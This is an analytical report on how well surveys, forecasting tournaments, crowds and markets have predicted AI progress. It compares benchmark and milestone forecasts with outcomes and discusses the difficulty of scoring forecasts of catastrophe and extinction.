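The longest-running survey of AI researchers began in 2016, so some of its forecasts are old enough to check. AI Impacts, a research group, asked people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, when AI would be able to do various tasks. It repeated the survey in 2022 and again in October 2023, when it added researchers from four other conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which another team asked NeurIPS and ICML researchers similar questions.

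| Survey | Researchers from | Responses | 50% chance of human-level AI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two conferences | 352 | 2061 |
| 2019 | The same two | 296 | 2060 |
| 2022 | The same two | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Six conferences and journals | 2,778 | 2047 |

The response rate for the AI Impacts surveys fell from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. A low rate could bias the results if people who expect rapid progress are more likely to respond, so Grace and colleagues kept their invitations vague about the subject and offered participants $50. They found no sign that non-response had affected the results much. In 2023, researchers from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the wider sample does not explain why the date moved 13 years in little more than a year. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*,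 the 2023 survey was still the most recent large one in early 2026.

### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

The 2016 survey covered 32 tasks, from folding laundry to winning the Putnam mathematics competition. Some respondents estimated the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023) checked which tasks AI had publicly done by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, and compared the results with the median forecasts for five and a half years, to allow labs a year to build each system. The forecasts implied that AI would have done about nine of the tasks, and it had done ten.

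The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), which Levermore considers fairly good. The score would have worsened to about 0.27 if every date had been 1.5 times as far away, and to 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times closer. So the experts' dates were not much too early or too late overall.

The experts look less skilled when compared with the base rate. Someone who gave every task a 31% chance (10 out of 32) would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known that figure in 2016, so this is a demanding comparison, but it shows that the experts were not very good at telling which tasks would come first. Levermore's method of rounding most forecasts down to 10%, 50% or 90% does not explain this, because reading the probabilities off a straight line between each task's median answers gives a score of 0.22.

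| Median forecast | Done by February 2023 | Not done |
|---|---|---|
| At least a 50% chance by then (8 tasks) | Grouping unfamiliar objects, sorting very large lists, answering factual questions, winning at poker | *StarCraft*, *Angry Birds*, Atari games after 20 minutes' practice, folding laundry |
| Less than a 50% chance (24 tasks) | Turning a photograph into video, transcribing speech, writing Python code, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no definite answer, explaining its own game play | The other 18 |

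The experts had expected each of the six tasks in the lower row to take ten years, so all six arrived at least three and a half years early. Most of the six involve language or code, while the four overdue tasks are all games or robotics. These errors cancelled out in the total, but they would still have misled companies planning specific products, because the experts expected transcription too late and laundry robots too early.

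Labs may have been able to achieve some of the missing tasks but not tried. Levermore's 90% range for the number achieved is seven to 15, and if the true number was 15, the experts clearly expected slower progress than occurred.

A much larger error has since appeared in the 2023 survey, whose combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, by 2050. AI solved one less than three years after the survey. The forecast was also hard to reconcile with the survey's 2047 date for machines that can do every task, which would include solving such problems. But solving them was only one of 39 tasks, and it stands out because it has already happened. If the experts were too early by as much in expecting AI to install electrical wiring within 17 years, that error won't be visible until the 2040s.

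### Why one survey gave both 2047 and 2116

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labour", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

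The surveys in 2016 and 2022 also produced gaps of more than 60 years between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, even though an occupation is largely a collection of tasks and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they point to several differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Before the question about occupations, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind.

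Respondents may also have misread the second question as asking when employers would replace everyone, although they were told in both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes this mistake when it describes the later date as requiring economic deployment.

The method of combining answers can push a date back further. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. If 40% of respondents think full automation has almost no chance this century, the other 60% must give it an average chance of 83% for the combined forecast to reach 50%. A sceptical minority can therefore delay that point by decades, even if most respondents expect it much sooner.

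Answers to the question about tasks also depended on how it was framed. Half the respondents gave the years by which machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% date was 2040 (17 years away) in the first group's answers and 2057 (34 years away) in the second group's. Nobody knows which framing is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

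The 2016 survey could now help to show whether asking for years or for probabilities gives more accurate forecasts. When respondents gave years, their median forecast was a 50% chance of an AI-written top-40 song within ten years, but when they gave probabilities, the median for the same period was 27.5%. Those ten years ended in summer 2026, so researchers could compare the two framings' Brier scores on all 32 tasks. Levermore couldn't do this in 2023 because none of the dates in the probability framing had passed.

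Wording can matter even more for small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly a factor of a million depending on how the researchers asked. They gave much lower answers if they had first seen the odds of other rare events.

### Delphi studies on AI

None of these surveys was a Delphi study, because respondents did not see one another's answers and then revise their own. In the best-known Delphi work on forecasting AI, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew up a research agenda, published in 2021. Panellists ranked the questions and methods that forecasting researchers should prioritise, and placed checking old forecasts against events near the top. The study made no forecasts of AI progress that could be scored.

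Gruetzemacher also led a 2018 survey of people at AI conferences, which did collect dated forecasts. The median respondent thought AI could feasibly automate about 20% of paid human tasks at the time and expected this to reach 40% in five years. That deadline has passed, but nobody measures this share, so the forecast can't be scored either.

More recent panels have estimated cyber risk. In 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, using a Delphi study for some of the numbers. Experts gave conditional estimates, without dates, of how an AI system with a given score on hacking benchmarks would change the number of attackers, their chances of success and the damage they did. Researchers could test some of the success rates by giving people AI tools in a controlled trial, but attackers don't report their numbers or which model they used. A study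 would be more useful for measuring calibration if it also asked the panel to forecast something countable, such as the number of AI-assisted attacks that a named agency will confirm next year.

### LEAP's first results

LEAP, which began in June 2025, is much easier to score because most of its questions specify a date and a source. Its second survey, *Wave 2* (2025), had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

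Murphy and colleagues report that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, while the public expected slower progress. Forecasts did not differ systematically between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, so a different mix of these professions would probably have given similar forecasts.

Few of LEAP's deadlines have passed, and the institute does not appear to have published an overall accuracy report by early December 2026. But events have already made some of the forecasts out of date.

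| Question | Median expert's forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Best score on FrontierMath | 75% by the end of 2030 | 87% by mid-2026 |
| When AI will beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | 2030 | Statistically level in July 2026 |
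| AI solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 20% by the end of 2030 | AI solved two in 2026 |

The programming forecast was the furthest off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score to take five years to reach 33%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it almost at once. However, a reader commented that the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a forecast of 14% amounts to about two. With so few problems, the standard error of a score is about 12 percentage points, so the size of the miss is uncertain.

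On ForecastBench, the superforecasters came closest, with a median forecast of 2028, against 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* explains that many of them thought an early AI win would mean little. They argued that the benchmark had many questions on weather, sport and finance, where access to data helps, and that one of the new systems entering every two weeks would eventually win by chance.

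All four forecasts seem to have underestimated AI progress, as did the experts' forecasts of AI benchmarks in the XPT. But early results are biased toward showing underestimates, because a best score can pass a forecast years before its deadline, while a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline arrives. The four results also aren't independent, since they all depend on how well AI models reason and come from the same few generations of models.

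LEAP's questions about the physical world and the economy will be a better check on whether experts underestimate AI in general. The median expert expected driverless taxis to provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, expected 2.2%, mainly because of regulation and the time it takes to expand from city to city. If Mayland is right, the panel will have underestimated progress in mathematics but overestimated the spread of driverless taxis, a mix of errors much like that of the researchers in 2016.

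The background information that LEAP gives its panellists could also affect the accuracy of their forecasts. When LEAP asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, it cited an estimate of 2% for current use, and the median expert forecast 18%. A later version of the study behind that estimate gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast might have been higher if panellists had seen that figure instead.

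### AI and the Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP panellists forecast whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" another by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040.

The median expert gave 10%, 20% and 60% for the three dates, but opinions varied widely. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the middle half of answers ran from 30% to 81%. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 20.5%, almost identical to the experts'.

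On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations can break down, with part of the fluid moving infinitely fast. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI. The community that maintains Lean certified it the next day. The event that LEAP asked about had already happened in September, so the Riemann proof was the second success.

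The question may still take years to resolve. Under LEAP's rule, the answer is "yes" only if there are credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute by the deadline that AI found a solution, or that people found one with substantial AI help. Otherwise, the answer is "no". For the help to count as substantial, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that mathematicians probably couldn't have produced it without AI.

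In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland gives only a 2% chance for 2027 on LEAP's question and treats that date as practically ruled out, because he takes Clay's prize rules as the standard. Clay will consider a prize only after a recognised outlet has published the solution, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. Clay's decision on the Poincaré conjecture came seven years after publication, and a similar delay now would take the decision past 2030.

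LEAP's rule does not mention a prize, so a public statement from Clay that AI had solved the problem might satisfy it. That could matter because OpenAI does not intend to seek the prize money, according to TVP World. The organisers will have to decide what counts as a report, and the experts' score depends heavily on their decision.

| Deadline | Median expert | Mayland | Expert Brier score if "yes" | Expert Brier score if "no" |
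|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 2% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 40% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

If Clay takes until 2031, the experts' forecasts for 2027 and 2030 will score very well, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. Anyone using LEAP to judge what experts know about AI should therefore record two results, one under the official rule and one based on the date of the first computer-checked proof.

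The second result doesn't clearly measure the experts' accuracy either, because they weren't forecasting that date. Many who gave low probabilities said that Clay's two-year rule made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible whatever AI could do. A median of 10% for 2027 could reflect doubts about AI, or a belief that AI might well succeed but Clay would be slow.

Whether AI solved the problem independently is also debatable. Both the OpenAI team and a rival team relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the proof as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. LEAP's wording covers either case, but a stricter question might not. Metaculus (2024), for example, asked when an AI "operating independently" would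 solve one of the problems and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In one snapshot, 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of success before 2030.

One event would be weak evidence about calibration even if Clay had confirmed the result the same day. Suppose a client had thought it equally likely that the experts were well calibrated about AI and mathematics, or that events they gave a 20% chance had a 60% chance. A "yes" by 2030 would make the second view three times as likely as the first. That is a reason to suspect the experts were too cautious, but it is far from proof. The Riemann hypothesis adds less evidence than a second independent event would, because the same burst of progress in AI produced both results.

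Extrapolating from the historical rate would have done about as well as the panel. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, a rate of 4% a year. At that rate, the chance that anyone would solve another by the end of 2030, with or without AI, was about 19%. The median expert gave AI a 20% chance, which was hardly higher, at a time when AI's mathematical ability was improving quickly.

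The panellists' written reasons are more informative than the score. According to LEAP, those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He had said in January 2025 that the company might be 12 to 18 months away from solving one of the problems, which press coverage later suggested was Navier–Stokes. A different company solved it 20 months after his statement. Some panellists with low forecasts cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Others argued that AI could only recombine known techniques, but building on a known technique was enough for AI to solve Navier–Stokes.

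## How tournaments and markets have done on AI progress

LEAP's experts expected AI to improve at mathematics more slowly than it has, but few of their forecasts have resolved. The XPT took place three years earlier, and its organisers have already scored superforecasters and domain experts on the same AI questions. The 169 participants made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

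### How the XPT worked

The usual figures for the XPT are 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these are probably swapped, because Hadshar reports that 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI risk. About 30 AI specialists also answered them.

Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

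1. Participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts and made its final changes.

Participants also explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-term ones. There were 59 questions, so the institute's total of 172 presumably counts each deadline separately.

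The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions resolving fairly soon and gave prizes for explanations that helped others forecast better. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting the other superforecasters' and experts' answers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

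Participants had little time for 59 questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part. He thought the debate was too thin and did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. Another participant, who disagreed with McCluskey about AI risk, commented there that most of those worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning.

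The experts were also an unusual sample. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement work on preventing human extinction.

### Four AI results that surprised both groups

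The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
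| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad result is the easiest to interpret. Both groups thought an AI gold medal so soon was very unlikely, but the experts gave it nearly four times the probability the superforecasters did.

The other percentages are harder to interpret because a benchmark score can take many values. If 9.3% was the chance superforecasters gave to a MATH score at least as high as the real one, they expected much slower progress, since a well-calibrated forecaster's figures would average 50% over many such questions. If it was the chance of a score within a narrow band, 9.3% might be a good forecast. The institute says all three scores were significantly higher than participants had anticipated, which fits the first interpretation better.

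The four outcomes together would favour the experts by about 65 to one if each row were a separate yes-or-no event, but by only about three to one if one burst of AI progress caused all four.

### Accuracy over all 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts answering questions in their own fields were no more accurate overall than superforecasters. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both did much better than educated members of the public, whose score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

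Combining forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing between the groups did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. If scores followed a bell curve, that would be the difference between the 50th percentile and about the 84th.

Individual participants did not beat either a "no change" forecast or trend extrapolation. The median forecast did not beat trend extrapolation either, though there was weak evidence that it beat "no change". The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who gives a 3% chance to an event that doesn't happen will always score slightly worse than a rule that gives it a 0% chance.

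The "no change" rule would still have failed badly on the MATH benchmark, where the best score rose from 7% to 50% in the middle of 2022 and reached 69.6% a year later.

### Did the experts know more about AI, or just expect more change?

The experts may have done better on the four AI questions because they understood the technology, or because specialists expect a lot of change in their own fields and AI happened to change a lot. The climate questions help separate these explanations, because green technology progressed more slowly than either group expected.

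| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

In both cases the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did and were less accurate. Since the climate specialists and the AI specialists were different people, this suggests that people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it. That tendency would have made AI experts look good in these years whatever they knew.

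There is some evidence that the AI experts were better informed. In June 2022 Google published Minerva, which raised the MATH record to 50%. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, points out that in the XPT's first stage the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% by 2024, leaving almost no room for improvement in two years. The experts did not make this mistake. They may just have heard about Minerva in time, while some superforecasters may have run out of time to look for recent results. An organiser could remove this advantage by sending everyone the latest scores. But the superforecasters' final forecasts for 2024 were also lower than the experts', so missing the news about Minerva doesn't explain the whole gap.

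A stronger test of the experts' understanding would use AI questions on which little happened. Experts who understood the field should have given higher probabilities than superforecasters to the advances that happened and lower probabilities to those that didn't. Progress was fast on all four questions in the first table, so they can't show whether the experts did both. AI researchers did poorly on such a test in the 2016 survey, where they expected laundry-folding robots too early and speech transcription too late. The XPT is therefore good evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI progress in 2022, but only weak evidence that the experts could tell which parts of the field would advance quickly.

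### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

The two groups disagreed much more about the long run. The XPT defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. Hadshar gives the median probabilities that AI would cause each.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
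| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Across all threats, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median expert gave 20% and 6%. The superforecasters' figures depend on which forecasters the organisers recruited. In summer 2022, the Metaculus crowd gave a 30% chance of a similarly defined global catastrophe, according to Astral Codex Ten.

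The superforecasters and experts differed on AI extinction risk mostly because they disagreed about what would happen once AGI existed, and only a little because they expected it at different times. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it. The comparison is rough because only the original question specified that AI had to be the cause.

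Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that participants looked for evidence for what they already believed because nobody would be able to prove them wrong for decades. Consistent with this explanation, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run. These participants also overestimated how worried others were.

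Participants also give more ordinary reasons. One had to wait more than a week for most replies and by then had forgotten the details. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, but more time and a narrower subject didn't solve the problem. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and understood one another's arguments, but still barely converged.

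In the XPT, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on any long-run risk, so short-run accuracy doesn't show which side to trust. This is a weak test, since the 38 questions covered several subjects and the groups hardly differed in skill. Using only the AI questions would not be much better. Participants who expected fast progress would score higher, but someone who correctly predicts the speed of AI progress can still be wrong about its dangers.

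The forecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The top fifth of experts gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for all experts, but that was only five people. Superforecasters did better than experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another, so their scores may reflect familiarity with each other's views more than insight into AI.

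Despite the disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks.

### Jacob Steinhardt's contest

The XPT's forecasters could have taken a warning from an earlier set of forecasts. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Hypermind's forecasters predicted the best scores AI systems would have reached on MATH, MMLU and two computer vision tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

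| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising deliberately altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% ranges. On MATH, the crowd had expected just over 50% in 2025, so progress was three years ahead of its forecast. But Google published Minerva, the model behind the MATH result, on the day the question resolved. If Google had published it a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. Progress on a benchmark can come in jumps, so a forecast for a single date may look much too high or much too low depending on whether the date falls before or after a jump.

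Weak incentives may explain some of the error, since each participant could expect only about $20 per question. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter in some cases. Neither problem affected Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. Steinhardt paid them around $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score, and the 2022 result was already near the 75th percentile of their range.

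Steinhardt compared his own forecasts for June 2023 with other people's. The MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his range, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, was at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well or slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had a month's more information, but their median for MMLU had been only 72.5% in July 2022, and the result was far outside their final range. Steinhardt had already said publicly that 72.5% looked too low, because a combination of two existing models would probably score about 74%.

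The XPT had no questions for 2023, so Steinhardt judged its participants by comparing their 2024 forecasts with those on Metaculus a year later. The XPT's superforecasters and experts had each named a value that they thought the best MMLU score had only a 5% chance of exceeding. Metaculus gave a 50% chance of exceeding the superforecasters' value and a 30% chance of exceeding the experts' value. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the XPT's experts, the XPT's superforecasters and Hypermind. The institute's later results confirmed that the XPT's experts had been closer than its superforecasters on both benchmarks. The rest of the ranking is based on only two questions, and Steinhardt was judging his own forecasts.

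The contest can't establish that machine-learning researchers improved their calibration in the second year while superforecasters did not, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* draws that conclusion from it. Steinhardt's evidence about researchers came from informal conversations in the first year and from written forecasts with small rewards for accuracy in the second. He suspected that the extra effort made much of the difference, and that experts willing to record a forecast may be better at forecasting than those who aren't. A client who wants an expert's forecast should therefore ask for a written probability distribution rather than rely on remarks in a meeting.

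### Metaculus and real-money markets

In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned the largest set of Metaculus questions on AI. The 111 questions had deadlines from six months to more than six years away. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, counts 69 that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, so more than a third still had no clear answer after four years.

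The crowd's best-known forecasts up to about a year ahead have been good. It did well in Steinhardt's comparison and came within two points of the top FrontierMath score for 2025. Its record over several years looks worse. In July 2022 it expected an AI to win olympiad gold in about seven years, but AI systems reached that standard in three. In 2024 it expected an AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem independently in about 2035. AI's success in 2026 has not yet met that forecast's stricter conditions.

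Those two misses are milestones that arrived earlier than forecast, so a full record of the crowd's long-range forecasts might look better. The FrontierMath and Millennium forecasts also came from fewer people than many expert panels include.

Nobody appears to have published a calibration record for real-money markets on AI specifically. The outcome of a single contract is little evidence of calibration. For example, the Polymarket contract on a FrontierMath score of at least 90% in 2025 should have paid people who bet "no", because the best score was far lower. But traders who bought "no" at 60 cents and at 95 cents would both have been right, so judging the market's estimate requires its price at a fixed time before the deadline. General studies of Polymarket and Kalshi can't substitute for a record on AI, because they found that errors vary by subject and by the time remaining.

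Anyone building such a record would have to decide how to count markets with many possible answers. Suppose ten companies could have the leading model at the end of the year, and traders price two of them at 50 cents each and the other eight at almost nothing. One of the two favorites wins. Counted as ten separate contracts, the market has an average Brier score of about 0.05, which looks excellent even though the traders had no idea which favorite would win. Counting the market as one question would be fairer.

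### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The AI Digest survey is the most detailed check on newer forecasts. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the survey's 421 respondents answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model during that time. The table gives the record after that announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 and the actual result, as Epoch AI reports them. The last two columns compare the size of the crowd's error with that of a "no change" forecast.

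| Benchmark | Record after o3 | Median forecast | Result | Crowd's error | "No change" error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 47 points |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points | 48.1 points |
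| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points | 16.7 points |

On all five benchmarks, the crowd's forecasts were more accurate than a forecast of no change, a baseline that individual forecasters in the XPT failed to beat overall. Trend extrapolation would be a harder baseline to beat. Epoch AI found that many respondents hadn't extrapolated the trend on Cybench and had instead argued that the benchmark was hard. Others thought that laboratories would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because that would invite scrutiny.

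Respondents did less well on questions about AI's effects. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. But many seemed to assume that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. They overestimated the share of Americans who would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the figure was about 0.6%.

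Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge accuracy. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI removed the category from its framework, which is a risk for any question that depends on a company's own classification.

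Beliefs about the long run didn't predict accuracy here either. Respondents who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected this later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

AI Digest has also run a survey for 2026. Most of its questions can't resolve until the year ends, so it had no final results in early December.

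### Do newer forecasts still run low?

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI on some subjects, including biology. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, in which biology experts and superforecasters forecast how AI would affect biological risks. One capability they expected in the future already existed. Epoch AI says they drastically underestimated how much language models could help people with biological work.

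The XPT superforecasters' error on the MATH benchmark was partly that they misjudged what models could already do. Before asking when a model will reach a given level, an organiser can run the best available models on the test and show participants the scores. Without those scores, participants may make a forecast for 2030 that is already wrong, as the superforecasters' first MATH forecasts nearly were.

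Forecasts about a year ahead are no longer consistently biased. Of the seven quantities in the 2025 survey, the median forecast was clearly too low for three (Cybench, OSWorld and revenue), too high for two (SWE-bench Verified and public concern) and about right for the other two. The Metaculus forecast for FrontierMath was slightly too high. Forecasters may have learned from the surprises of 2022 and 2023, but the 2025 respondents were also a different group, mostly people who followed AI closely. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

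Forecasts for several years ahead still look too low where they can already be checked, as LEAP's do on mathematics and programming. No one can tell which forecasts are too high until their deadlines pass.

Raising every forecast by the same amount would therefore be a poor correction. On the four benchmarks in the 2025 survey that use percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of 10.1 points. The best single adjustment, chosen after the results were known, would have reduced that only to 9.8, because it would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but worsened those for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath.

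## Assessing forecasts whose outcome cannot be checked in time

The median AI expert in the XPT gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Outcomes would struggle to separate forecasts this low even if the events were survivable. Suppose a forecaster gives each of many unrelated disasters a 3% chance, and none of them happens. Analysts usually reject a forecast if the results would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring had it been right. The number of uneventful questions they need, *n*, is the smallest that satisfies

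(1 − 0.03)^*n* < 0.05

which is 99. For a forecast of 0.38%, it is 787. (Dividing three by the probability gives nearly the same answers.) Even 99 questions may not be enough. If the true chance is 0.38%, there is still a 31% chance that at least one of the 99 disasters happens, and one is enough to stop the analyst rejecting 3%. Extinction offers no such series, since it can happen only once.

A good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of accuracy on such small probabilities. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that IARPA's question writers aimed for events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening. As a rough illustration, they suggest that a warning system based on superforecasters' forecasts could catch half the events that happen while raising false alarms for about 16% of those that don't. With that level of skill, about a quarter of the alarms would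 be genuine if one event in ten happened, but only about one alarm in 320 would be if one event in 1,000 happened.

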